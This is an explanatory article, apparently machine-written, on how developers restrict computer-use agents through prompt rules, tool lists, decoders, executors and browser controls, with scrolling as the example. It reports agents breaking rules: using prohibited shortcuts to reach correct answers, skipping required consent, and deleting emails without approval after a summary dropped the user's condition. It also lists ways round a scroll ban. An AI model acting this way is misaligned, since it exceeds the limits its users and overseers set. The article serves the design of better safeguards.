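# Prompt rules and interface restrictions in computer-use agents

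## How a computer-use agent acts, and where a rule can be placed

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a browser or a desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling. A web agent is one that works only inside a browser. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer models that developers can use this way for jobs such as filling in forms, testing websites or collecting prices from shops.

The model receives text and images and returns text. It has no direct contact with the browser. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the harness "acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

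Developers often want to limit what an agent does, such as by keeping it on one website or making it stop clicking a button that does not respond. They can write the limit into the model's instructions or build it into the software. Following a single action from one screenshot to the next makes the difference easier to understand.

### One step, from screenshot to screenshot

Suppose an agent has to find the price of a software company's annual team plan. The price is 4,000 pixels down the page, and the browser window shows 900 pixels at a time.

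The step begins with an observation, for which the harness takes a screenshot of the window. At this point the window shows a logo and a menu but no prices. Some harnesses send page text with the screenshot or instead of it. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a ready-made set of browser actions, the harness can return the page's accessibility tree, an outline of links, buttons and other elements that browsers maintain for screen readers. By default the outline covers only what is visible in the window, but another setting adds the rest of the page. Whether the first observation includes the price depends on how the harness reads the page.

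Next the harness builds the prompt. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains that language models keep no memory between requests, so the harness has to resend the task, the standing instructions, the available actions and a record of earlier steps. That record can be incomplete. In *WebFovea* (Han, 2026), for example, a web agent's harness resends the full text of earlier thoughts and actions but only the five latest screenshots, so by the ninth step the model has no image of the second step's page to compare with the current one.

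The model then generates a reply. With the Gemini models in Google's *Computer use*, the reply contains an action, its arguments, and a short statement of intent. Here the action might be a downward scroll in the middle of the window, and the intent might be to look for the pricing table. If the reply gives no distance, the scroll covers 300 pixels.

Han divides a step into four stages: parsing, execution, feedback and observation. To parse this reply into a command, the harness reads the action's name and converts the coordinates, which Google's models give on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, into pixels. The executor, the part of the harness that carries actions out, passes the command to the browser, which scrolls the page by 300 pixels. The harness waits for the page to settle, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The screenshot still doesn't show the price. It takes eleven scrolls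 of 300 pixels to bring the price into view.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of an action, or when the harness reaches its step limit. The sample loop in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide to controlling a whole desktop, allows ten model calls by default. That would be too few for this task if each call scrolled only 300 pixels.

A model's reply can contain several actions, which the harness runs in order before the model receives a new observation. If developers want a person to confirm consequential actions, Anthropic advises them to make that check before each action runs, because a single reply can complete a multistep operation. Code that enforces any other rule also has to check before each action.

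### Five places for a limit

A developer can place a limit at five points along this path.

| Place | Information available there | What a limit there can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task, the latest observation and whatever history the harness resends | Nothing outright; it makes some actions less likely |
| Tool definition | The names and arguments of the actions on offer | The offer of an action, though not every attempt to use it |
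| Decoder | The reply so far and a formal description of valid calls | Any call that breaks that description, before the model completes it |
| Executor | The proposed action, the full log and the state of the page | Any proposed action that code can recognise as forbidden |
| Browser or network | Page events and outgoing requests, but usually not the task | Certain effects, such as loading a forbidden site, whatever caused them |

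A rule in the prompt can refer to anything that language can express. *Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions for its web agent, which include the line "Do not repeat actions unless page state visibly changed." If the model's reply ignores that line, the line has no further effect. But a written rule can still change how often the model proposes an action. *StateGate* (2026), which presents a framework for controlling agents' tool calls, therefore overgeneralizes when it says that with only prompt-level restrictions, a gate becomes "an ineffective natural-language sentence".

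The tool definition is the list of actions that the harness sends with the prompt. Google lets developers exclude actions from its list by name, and Anthropic lets them switch individual actions off. The model then has no description of the removed action but may still call it. Anthropic's *Tool reference* says the developer's code should return an error if Claude calls a disabled action. A developer who removes an action from the list therefore also needs the executor to check for calls to it.

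The decoder is the software that selects the model's output one token, or word fragment, at a time. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the decoder to tokens that fit the developer's schema, a formal description of the permitted arguments. If a custom browser tool takes the action's name as an argument, and the schema allows only click, type and find, the model cannot complete a call with "scroll" as the action. A fixed schema contains no information about the page, so it cannot forbid clicking the same unresponsive button twice. Anthropic does not offer this strict setting for its ready-made computer and browser toolsets. For the browser toolset, the limits on arguments are "stated to Claude, not enforced by the API", so the developer's code has to check them.

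The executor is the most versatile place to put a rule. In Han's agent, every action passes through a single executor function, which caps text searches at ten per task and page reloads at two. When the model exceeds a cap, the executor rejects the call and returns an explanation. In some replies, Google's service labels an action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation, but the developer's code has to act on that label.

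Finally, a rule can be placed in the browser or the network. OpenAI recommends an allow list of domains and actions, with everything else blocked. A network filter with such a list stops requests to unlisted sites, whether the agent typed the address or clicked a link. It does little to prevent scrolling, because scrolling a page that has already loaded often sends no request.

### Preference and admissibility

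Let h be the history up to the current step and x the instructions in the prompt. The model picks action a with probability p(a | h, x). Adding a written rule r to the prompt changes this probability to p(a | h, x + r).

If the rule works, the forbidden action becomes less likely but not necessarily impossible, and small probabilities add up over a long task. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a forbidden scroll to 2% at each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one scroll in 40 steps would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Real steps depend on one another, so the actual figure may differ, but the violation rate per attempt can still be far higher than the rate per action.

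A guard is code that checks a proposed action against a rule. It computes G(h, a), which equals 1 if the action may proceed and 0 if it may not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, who test such guards on agents in text-based environments, define the admissible actions as

A′(h) = { a ∈ A(h) : G(h, a) = 1 },

where A(h) contains all the actions the environment offers at that point. In their words, "text changes preference, whereas the constraint changes admissibility".

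A guard can act before or after the model chooses an action. Action masking removes the forbidden actions before the choice and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 100%. Suppose that on the pricing page the model would scroll with probability 90%, search the page for "team plan" with probability 6%, and report that there is no price with probability 4%. Masking the scroll makes each of the other two actions ten times as likely, so the model now has a 60% chance of searching and a 40% chance of reporting that there is no price.

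Masking requires a list of candidate actions to filter. An agent that clicks by pixel coordinate has more than a million possible clicks in a window of 1,440 by 900 pixels, not counting anything it might type. For free-form output of this kind, Zhao and colleagues have the guard reject a forbidden proposal and return a message. The message becomes part of the history h, and the model is called again to choose an action from a new distribution. A message that mentions the search function might well make the agent more likely to use it.

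Either way, the guarantee covers only what the guard's code represents. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), which uses computer-generated project episodes, similarly concludes that enforcement helps only to the extent that its task record and matching code are correct. When the record is wrong, the gate blocks correct actions.

### A simple rule and a difficult one

Take two rules that a developer might write: "Do not scroll" and "Replan when an action is repeated".

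The first forbids one type of action at all times. Written as a guard, it is G(h, a) = 0 whenever a is a scroll, regardless of the history h. Checking compliance means searching the log for scrolls, but the developer has to decide what counts as a scroll, because the Page Down key also moves the page and the log may record it as a keystroke.

The second rule is about as short but much harder to specify, because whether it applies depends on earlier actions. Two clicks three pixels apart probably hit the same button, so exact matching would miss the repetition, but eleven identical scrolls are a reasonable way to reach the price. Counting calls can also mislead, because one call to Anthropic's key action can press Page Down up to 100 times.

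Developers deal with this by adding conditions, some of which are easier to check than others. Li and colleagues permit repetition if the page has visibly changed, which code can check approximately by comparing the page before and after the action. Zhao and colleagues use one guard to block an immediate repetition when the observation is unchanged, and another to cover alternation between two actions. The prompt for Valente's coding agent forbids repeating a read or search "unless you still need missing information", a condition that code cannot check directly.

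A rule that demands a new plan is even harder to enforce. A guard can force a different action by rejecting the repeated click, but the model may then click the next button based on the same mistaken assumption about how the page works. Conversely, a sound new plan might be to close a pop-up and then try the original click again. The model's reply is a pair (z, a), where z is the reasoning text. Replanning concerns how z differs from earlier reasoning, but G(h, a) does not take the new z as input. A developer could pass z to the guard, but the guard would then have to distinguish a new strategy from a reworded old one.

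Even a suitable change to the text a model reads may not change the agent's behaviour. In 2026, Han took 10 tasks in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was looping and added notes that the last action had produced no detectable change. The model acknowledged the notes in its written thoughts, but the agent kept repeating the action. It solved none of the 10 tasks, with or without the notes.

### Obedience, enforcement and success

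Evaluators need separate evidence to determine whether the model obeyed a rule, whether the harness enforced it, and whether the task succeeded.

Whether a model obeys a rule depends on the actions it proposes. If the prompt includes the rule "Do not scroll" and the model proposes eleven scrolls, it has broken the rule eleven times, even if the executor rejects them all. A violation rate based on executed actions would be zero, so measuring obedience requires a log that includes rejected proposals.

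Enforcement concerns what the harness would do if the model proposed a forbidden action. A run without violations may reveal nothing about enforcement, because a model that never proposes a scroll never tests the guard. To test it, the developer has to supply a forbidden proposal deliberately. *StateGate* includes a check of this sort. It tampers with simulated files so that each gate should report an error, which exposes any gate that never does.

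Success concerns the result, so an agent may obey "Do not scroll" and fail by wrongly reporting that the page lists no price, or scroll against instructions and succeed by returning the right figure. Han found many correct answers that had been obtained by breaking rules. An early version of the agent could open any web address directly, and an audit of its run on 70 development tasks showed that 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as search engines and direct queries to websites' data services. The rules of the competition Han had entered prohibited both. The organisers also reviewed the agents' trajectories by hand, because such violations cannot be detected by counting correct answers.

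## How rules in the prompt work, and why agents break them

Developers of web agents write many behavioural rules into their prompts, and several have published them. Some rules ban a type of action outright, while others apply only under conditions the model has to check itself.

### Rules in published prompts

*WebVoyager* (2024) presents an early web agent that worked from labelled screenshots. The agent's short prompt allows one action per reply and bars it from "useless web elements like Login, Sign-in, donation", but the printed version has no rule against repeating an action. According to *OpenWebVoyager* (2024), a later project built on the same framework, the harness responded to failed actions by adding a message asking the model to check its choice of element and its formatting. A click that went through without changing the page would presumably not have triggered this message.

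The 2026 Avenir-Web prompt, by Li and colleagues, tells the agent not to repeat an action unless the page has visibly changed. It also forbids jumping to a web address, although its list of actions includes no way to do so. At every step, Li and colleagues add a ban on logging in. If the agent meets a login form, it must end the task and report failure. They call this a "soft constraint", though the wording is strict.

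Browser Use, an open-source library for building web agents, has a longer prompt, and copies of it are online. One copy, *browser-use提示词*, posted on a Chinese forum for software testers, includes the rule "Scroll ONLY if there are more pixels below or above the page." It also lists scrolling among the things to try when expected elements are missing. Another copy, Glama's *system prompt*, bans using the file system in tasks of fewer than ten steps, so the model has to estimate the number of steps before starting a task.

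A developer can also give the model a fact instead of a ban. In CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.toolkits.browser_toolkit*, the description of the scroll-down action states that if the page does not change, it has reached the bottom, which gives the model a reason to stop scrolling.

### Small error rates over long tasks

A small chance of violating a rule at each step adds up over a long task. If the model obeys the rule with probability q at every step, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a violation is qⁿ.

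| Compliance per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that complies with its rules on 99% of steps completes a 50-step task without a violation about 61% of the time. Raising that 61% to 95% requires compliance on 99.9% of steps, or a tenth as many violations.

Compliance that high is also hard to demonstrate. An agent that complies on 99% of steps would pass a 50-step test 61% of the time, so one clean run is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than 0.1% of steps, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent steps without a violation.

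Violations tend to cluster in practice, so the same number of violations affects fewer tasks than it would if steps were independent. For example, if 1% of steps are violations, 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each contain 500 violations. About 395 tasks would have at least one violation if they were independent, but at most 50 would if violations came in runs of ten.

Han's logs contain an example of clustering, although it involves a formatting error and not a broken rule. The model sometimes added stray control tokens to its replies, and the harness typed them into search boxes. Han found such tokens in 551 of 7,705 recorded steps (7%). Independent errors at that rate would have affected about 85% of task episodes of average length (25 steps), but these affected only 15 of 305 episodes (5%). The harness sent each reply back to the model as part of the history, so once a stray token had appeared,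 it recurred at later steps. A forbidden action that stays in the history could encourage further violations in the same way.

Violations also cluster because an agent has more reason to break a rule at some steps than at others. It has little reason to scroll while the whole page fits in the window, but a strong reason when the price it needs is further down. An average over all steps therefore understates the risk at the steps where the agent has the most reason to break the rule. Because violations cluster, evaluators should measure the share of tasks with a violation directly instead of calculating it from the rate per step.

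### Web agents with written policies

In *ST-WebAgentBench*, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) measured how well web agents follow written policies. They gave three agents 375 tasks in business software, including GitLab, a platform for software projects, and SuiteCRM, a customer database. A policy might require an agent to ask before deleting a customer record, stay out of certain pages or avoid inventing data for a form. The harness added the policies to every observation, so the model never had to recall them from an earlier step.

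Their main measure, completion under policy, gives credit only for tasks that the agent completes without breaking any policy:

CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0]

Here T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of violations in that task. The term in brackets equals 1 when the agent commits no violations.

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one policy in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

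A failed task scores zero on this measure whether or not the agent obeyed the policies, so the score is not a violation rate. An agent can also appear obedient because it fails early. The WebVoyager agent completed 12.8% of the tasks, and completed 10.3% without violating a policy. Levy and colleagues attribute the small gap to the agent rarely getting far enough for the policies to apply.

All three agents used GPT-4o, but AgentWorkflowMemory broke the rule to ask for consent 37 times and WorkArena-Legacy only 4 times. The harness and the rest of the prompt evidently also affect how well an agent obeys rules. Some of the violations may have been counted only because the agent worded its request differently, since the evaluation measured the text similarity between the request and a required message.

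Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Compounding could again explain much of this decline. An agent that follows each rule in 90% of tasks, independently of the others, would follow all five rules in only 59%. The comparison also uses different tasks, so it does not show what happens when a developer adds policies to the same task.

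Results also varied between attempts. AgentWorkflowMemory scored 20% when one success in three attempts was enough, but 5% when all three had to succeed without violations. However, Levy and colleagues also write that each agent ran the tasks once, so it is unclear how many attempts each figure is based on.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to agents built on 2026 models. They also don't show how much enforcement would have helped, because Levy and colleagues did not compare policies written as text with the same policies enforced in code. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison in text-based environments.

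### Prohibitions in long conversations

Models can become less likely to follow a written rule as a conversation grows longer. Gamage (2026) tested this with 12 models in 4,416 trials in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Each trial was a scripted text conversation about a faulty web application, with mock tools that returned prepared results. At the second turn, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the script included a request for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the response against all eight rules.

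Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Prohibitions failed more often than requirements in three of the four models for which Gamage had results for individual rules. The exception, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule.

Gamage ran every model at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token each time, so random sampling did not cause the violations. If the most probable response breaks a rule, removing randomness makes the violation more consistent.

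The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of turns. In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Failures rose with the total number of tokens, while the number of turns had no clear effect of its own. The content of the text also mattered. Gamage tested two models with neutral descriptions of similar length as well, and for those models the content of the cloud-computing descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the added effect.

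According to Gamage, the growing text draws the model's attention away from the rules. That does not obviously explain why the model still follows requirements. The reason may be that each time the model includes the incident number, it adds an example to the history that it can copy later, while obeying a ban leaves no example as explicit.

The agents in this experiment did not operate a browser, and a request for a detailed report encourages headings and bullet points in a way that a web page does not encourage scrolling. The agents also received the rules in a file during the conversation, whereas developers of computer-use agents usually put them in the standing instructions. Still, many limits on computer-use agents are prohibitions, and those agents' prompts are long. Han's agent received an average of 10,600 tokens per step. In Gamage's five-turn trials with the extra tool descriptions,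 the average was 12,600.

Restating the rules early enough restored compliance. Gamage estimates that Mistral Large 3's compliance fell below 50% after about 11 turns, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 17, so a developer could not time the reminder precisely. Restating the rules at every step avoids the timing problem, but the agents that Levy and colleagues tested broke policies even then.

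Developers might also try turning a prohibition into a requirement, such as changing "Do not scroll" to "Use the page search to find text". Gamage did not test this kind of rewording.

### Rules lost in a summary

When a history becomes too long, a harness may replace it with a summary, and the summary may leave out a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied this with an email agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to carry on but did not give it permission to delete anything.

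Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary left out the user's condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the condition.

Restating the condition in the first message after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. Deletions may have continued partly because a summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

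In a wider test on chat, tool use and text-based research, summaries kept an average of 17% of such conditions. Retention varied greatly with the material, ranging from 6.7% to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% in the tool-use setting when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

None of these agents operated a screen. For a computer-use agent, the risk of losing a rule depends on where the rule is. A rule in the standing instructions survives if the harness resends them in full. A rule that the user types halfway through a session is part of the history, and a summary of that history may omit it.

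Avenir-Web's harness works around this by summarising older steps but inserting the task's constraints, such as the login ban, separately into each new prompt. Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy for conditions that users add during a conversation. A separate component extracts the conditions and attaches them to the summary. It preserved more than 90% of the conditions, and models then chose the compliant answer to multiple-choice questions 93% to 96% of the time.

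### Ignoring a list of permitted options

Agents sometimes ignore a restriction they have just received. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million lines of logs from a system in which a planning agent assigned work to agents for web search, browsing and analysis. The planning and browsing agents used GPT-4.1, and the others used Gemini 2.5 Pro. When an agent tried to import a forbidden Python library, the environment returned an error, often with a list of permitted libraries. In multiple traces, the agent then tried a different forbidden library.

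Pei and colleagues give no count of these cases, but they counted 70 others in which an agent called a tool by the wrong name and failed to correct itself, although the error message listed the valid names. They conclude that agents treat an error as a signal to try again and overlook the solution it contains. Han's looping agent similarly acknowledged notes that the page had not changed, then repeated the action. The system Pei and colleagues studied included a browser agent, but the failures with libraries and tool names were not errors in clicking or scrolling.

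Pei and colleagues then had a model turn such errors into guidelines, which they added to the agents' prompts. They tested the agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several tools. Without the guidelines, the agents made 1,714 errors and solved 33% of the tasks. With the guidelines in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, errors fell to 1,461 and the success rate rose to 46%. With the guidelines in the user prompt instead, errors fell to 1,000, but the agents solved only 41% of the tasks. Pei and colleagues suspect that the agents followed the guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stopped exploring too early. If they are right, developers who get agents to obey a rule more often may find that the agents complete fewer tasks.

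### The case for written rules

A written rule takes one sentence and no new code, so a developer can try it in minutes. It can also cover conditions that would be hard to program.

*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes such a rule from Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The model must ask the user for confirmation before "the final step of any task with external side effects", such as making a purchase or sending a message. It should not ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. On an unfamiliar website, code that receives only the coordinates of a click cannot easily determine whether the button places an order, but the model can read the page and make a reasonable judgement.

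Han also used written rules for behavior that the software could not prevent. The prompt contains fourteen constraints. One requires the agent to answer only from what it saw during the session, and another allows it to finish only when the answer is visible in the current screenshot. In the last 24-task test before the final competition entry, the agent reached every final page through the website's own interface and never visited a search engine. The written constraints do not fully explain this result, because Han had also removed the action for opening web addresses.

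Developers can often improve a rule by rewording it. Browser Use's *Prompting Guide* recommends specific, numbered steps over open-ended requests. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which describes a method for improving agents' prompts over repeated trials, prints a rule before and after revision. The original required a web agent to confirm that an element's ID number existed in the latest version of the page. The revision adds that these numbers change at every step and instructs the agent, "NEVER reuse an ID from a previous step's reasoning." The new wording identifies a specific mistake and explains why to avoid it, but a single example cannot show how much this helped.

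Han tested one wording change on a very small scale. The agent's find_text tool scrolls to a given phrase, and its read_text tool returns the text near a label so that the model can check a value. The model was often confident when it was wrong, so Han didn't want to let it decide when to check and used fixed triggers in the prompt, such as "if your answer is a specific value, call read_text once before finished".

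On six selected tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting the advice on find_text as a fixed trigger raised its use from two tasks to three, a difference that could easily be chance. The instruction for read_text had been a fixed trigger from the start, and the agent used that tool in five of the tasks, but none of those tasks succeeded as a result. The model had looked up short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements on the page. This test gives little support to Han's general recommendation of fixed triggers, though the advice may be sound.

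### A benchmark that relied on its prompts

Researchers sometimes depend on written rules to keep an experiment fair. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that operate a graphical desktop with agents that use text commands, on 440 tasks in 18 applications. The graphical agents had to work through visible windows and menus. The command-line agents had to make their changes with an approved set of commands for each application. Zhou and colleagues "enforce this constraint through the agent prompts".

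The command-line agents had a general-purpose shell, which can edit files directly. Their prompt allowed them to inspect files and run approved commands in the shell, but not to change files with Python or another general tool. The graphical agents' prompt banned opening a terminal to run commands, even through the desktop menus.

The best graphical agent, using GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, using GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. Automated checks of the final files and settings determined these scores. The checks generally cannot detect whether an agent changed a file with an approved command or edited it directly.

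Zhou and colleagues do not report auditing compliance or counting violations. They examined 80 failed attempts from each of the two best agents, but this sample excludes attempts in which an agent broke the rules and succeeded. Successful attempts need checking too, because Han found shortcuts behind many correct answers.

There is some evidence that the prompts had an effect. One command-line agent found no workable approved command for relabelling objects in a design file, so it declared the task infeasible, as its prompt required. If other command-line agents edited files directly, their score is too high and the true gap is larger than reported. If graphical agents opened a terminal, that would have the opposite effect. Searching the successful trajectories for terminal windows and file-editing commands would largely show whether agents broke these rules.

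## Taking an action away, with scrolling as the example

Zhou and colleagues relied on a prompt to keep their graphical agents out of the terminal. They could have removed the terminal from the desktop, and then nobody would have needed to search the trajectories for violations. Removing an action means the developer doesn't have to rely on the model following the prompt, but only if the agent has no other way to get the same result.

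Scrolling is a good test case because almost every computer-use agent can do it, developers have practical reasons to prevent it, and a browser offers many other ways to move a page.

### Four ways to remove an action

The simplest method is to leave the action out of the tool definition. On the pricing page, the model would then receive a list of actions that includes clicking and typing but not scrolling. It would receive no prohibition or error message.

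Leaving an action out of the tool does not guarantee that the model won't call it. In a GitHub bug report, *Exclusion of Tools Are Not Respected for Computer Use*, sarinali describes a script that excludes six actions from Google's tool, including navigate, which opens a web address, and then prompts the model to go to a page on GitHub. According to sarinali, two preview models, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 3 Flash, called excluded actions. sarinali does not say how often this happened. Google's current examples use a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

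The executor determines what happens after such a call. The sample Python executor in Google's guide opens the address whenever the model calls navigate, without checking whether the developer excluded that action. A developer who copied the code would still be relying on the model not to call navigate.

Masking works in the decoder, which scores every possible next token. The mask sets the score of any token that would lead to "scroll" to minus infinity, so the model cannot complete a call with that name. The model gets no explanation. If it has already planned to scroll down in its reasoning, the mask forces it to finish with some other action, and the resulting call could be valid but make little sense. Developers can use this method if they run the model themselves or if the vendor enforces a schema.

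Action masking comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Programs that learn to play games use it to rule out illegal moves. A related method, shielding, applies the idea to safety. Engineers write a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, then use both to compute a shield, which identifies actions that could break the rule. The shield either removes those actions before the program chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. It can guarantee that the program follows the rule only to the extent that the simplified model matches the real environment.

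In reinforcement learning, the mask usually applies during training as well, so the program learns to do well with the actions it has. Developers of computer-use agents usually add a restriction after the model has learned to scroll.

If the executor rejects forbidden actions, none that its code recognises will reach the browser, but each attempt still uses a model call. Anthropic advises developers to make each error message specific, "because Claude reads it and adapts". On the pricing page, a useful message would state that scrolling is disabled and name the search tool. The model may still ignore the message, just as the agents that Pei and colleagues studied ignored the lists of permitted libraries they were given.

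A rejection can also cancel permitted actions. When a reply contains several actions, Anthropic tells developers to stop at the first failure and return an error for each of the rest. If Claude proposes a scroll, a click and a screenshot together, refusing the scroll cancels the other two.

An executor can also drop an action silently, sometimes by accident. Google's sample Python executor has code for clicking, typing and opening addresses but none for scrolling. If the model calls scroll, the code prints a warning for the developer and returns an empty result. The model receives a screenshot of the same page with no sign of an error, so it may well try again.

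Finally, a developer can block scrolling in the browser by adding a style rule to the page, as many websites do while a pop-up is open. The mouse wheel, the Page Down key and the scroll bar then no longer move the page. Scripts and links to other parts of the page can still move it, and panels with their own scroll bars need separate rules. Unless the harness adds a message, the model again gets no explanation of why the page did not move.

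A network filter does little to stop scrolling. At most, it can block the requests that some pages make to load more items as the user scrolls. When it blocks a whole site, the model typically receives a screenshot of the browser's error page.

### What developers can switch off

Google Cloud's programming reference gives two reasons for excluding a predefined action: to restrict the action space, or to replace Google's description of the action with a better one. The current browser tool has 20 actions, including one called scroll.

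The older Gemini 2.5 tool could scroll the whole page with scroll_document or scroll at a given point with scroll_at. To run the model on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, Google excluded scroll_document and seven other actions but kept scroll_at. Google was adapting the tool to a phone, not trying to ban scrolling. A developer who copied its list of exclusions to prevent scrolling would have left the agent able to scroll with scroll_at.

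Anthropic's desktop toolset has 17 actions, and developers can switch off each one. The browser toolset has 31, and developers who want to ban scrolling there have to switch off both scroll and scroll_to, which brings a chosen element into view. Anthropic adds actions to a toolset only when it releases a new dated version, so a complete list of exclusions stays complete until the developer upgrades. These switches belong to the toolsets dated August 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 and several earlier models can control a desktop only through an older version of Anthropic's tool.

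OpenAI's computer tool can request nine actions, including scroll, keypress and drag. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from the cloud browser company Steel, describes this set of actions as fixed by OpenAI. A developer who uses the tool unmodified would therefore have to refuse scroll requests in the executor.

H Company, a French company that runs browser agents on its own platform, gives developers less control. Developers choose whether the agent receives screenshots, text or both at each step, and that choice determines which actions it can take. The default mode uses screenshots and lets the agent scroll. H Company offers no editable list of actions and tells developers to influence the agent's choices through written instructions, so in this mode they can forbid scrolling only with a written rule.

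### Other ways to scroll

If a developer removes every action with "scroll" in its name, the agent on the pricing page can still reach the price in several ways.

| Way to move the page | How a guard could recognise it | What else a block would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Page Down, End, Space or arrow keys | The key's name | Typing spaces, moving through text and menus |
| Tab key, which can bring the next link or field into view | The key's name | Moving between form fields |
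| Dragging the scroll bar | A drag that starts on the bar | Very little, if the guard knows where every scroll bar is |
| In-page search, such as Ctrl+F | The key combination or the tool's name | Finding text quickly |
| Link to another part of the same page | The link's destination | Menus that rely on such links |
| Script that moves the page | The code, which can take many forms | Most other uses of scripts |

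The vendors' tools support many of these replacements for scrolling. In Anthropic's browser toolset, the model can hold the Down arrow for up to 30 seconds with one action. It can also drag the scroll bar, either with a single drag action or with separate actions that press the mouse button, move the pointer and release the button. A guard that checks only for the word "drag" would miss the second method. Browser Use's *Available Tools* also lists replacements. The find_text action scrolls to a given phrase, and send_keys presses keys.

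A prompt can even steer the model towards a substitute for a missing action. Anthropic notes that Claude may have trouble operating scroll bars with the mouse and suggests prompting it to use keyboard shortcuts. If a model with that advice in its prompt cannot call scroll, keyboard shortcuts are the obvious alternative.

Scripts are the hardest of these to check, since code can scroll a page in many ways. Anthropic leaves its JavaScript action off by default for security reasons. It also tells developers to refuse any address that does not begin with http or https, which prevents the model from passing the browser a script in place of a web address.

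### Defining the ban by its effect

Instead of listing every method, a developer can forbid the result. Let s be the list of scroll positions of the window and of every scrollable panel before an action, and s′ the same list afterwards. The rule is then

s′ = s after every action.

This covers Page Down, the scroll bar and any method the developer forgot. But a guard has to allow or block an action before it runs, and the next state, s′, is available to the harness only afterwards.

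One solution is to run the action, compare the scroll positions before and after, restore the old ones if they have changed, and notify the model. Much of the code may already exist, since Han's harness records both positions for every action so that it can report to the model whether anything happened. Restoring the position does not undo the action's other effects, though. A click may also have submitted a form, and a long list may have loaded more items.

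A rule about effects also covers page movement that the model did not choose. Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, can scroll an element into view before clicking it, and some pages move when a banner loads. The developer has to decide whether the ban covers all page movement or only movement the model chooses.

The answer depends on the purpose of the ban. If the developer wants to prevent wasted steps, a small scroll during a useful click does no harm. If the purpose is to test what an agent can do with only the first screen of a page, the scroll position is the wrong thing to check, because the agent could leave it at zero and zoom out with Ctrl and the minus key until the price fits in the window.

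### What takes the place of scrolling

If a harness sends only screenshots of the window, removing the scroll action hides everything below the first 900 pixels of the pricing page. The developer then has to give the agent another way to read the price, and often another way to click elements further down the page.

A very tall screenshot becomes hard to read when the harness shrinks it, though it seems the easiest replacement for scrolling. Shrinking a page from 5,000 pixels high to 900, for example, reduces 16-pixel text to about 3 pixels.

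The harness can instead send the text of the whole page. Anthropic's read_page action can return elements outside the window, each with a reference that the model can use to click that element. The developer's code handles the click, so the target does not have to be visible in a screenshot. An agent that clicks by pixel coordinate cannot press a button below the window.

Page text also has gaps. Han found values that appeared only when the pointer rested on a chart. Han also found websites that disguised digits with a special font, so the text behind the page did not match what a person would read. On one site, the disguised characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the agent needed.

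Another problem is that the text of a long page may not fit in a single observation. Anthropic tells developers to cut off read_page's output at 50,000 characters. H Company's text mode divides the page into chunks, whose approximate length the developer sets. The agent can move forwards or backwards through the chunks or jump to the one that contains a given phrase, and each observation includes its current position. This mode uses the fewest tokens of the three that H Company offers because it sends no images. It is read-only, so the agent can follow links by their address but cannot click or type.

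Moving through chunks is still a form of scrolling. An agent with no information about where to look could page back and forth as aimlessly as before, although the chunk number makes its position clearer.

A text-finding tool avoids this by taking the agent straight to the right place, provided the agent knows what wording the page uses. A search for "team plan" fails if the page calls the product "Business". The find action in Anthropic's toolset could solve this problem because it accepts a description, such as "add to cart button", and returns up to 20 matches, but the developer has to build the search behind it.

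Han's find_text tool returns no text, so the model still has to read the answer from the screenshot. In one task, the agent had failed after 40 steps before it succeeded in 12 with find_text. Han also kept the ordinary scroll action. One task is too few to show how often the tool helps.

### AgentOccam, which removed scrolling in 2024

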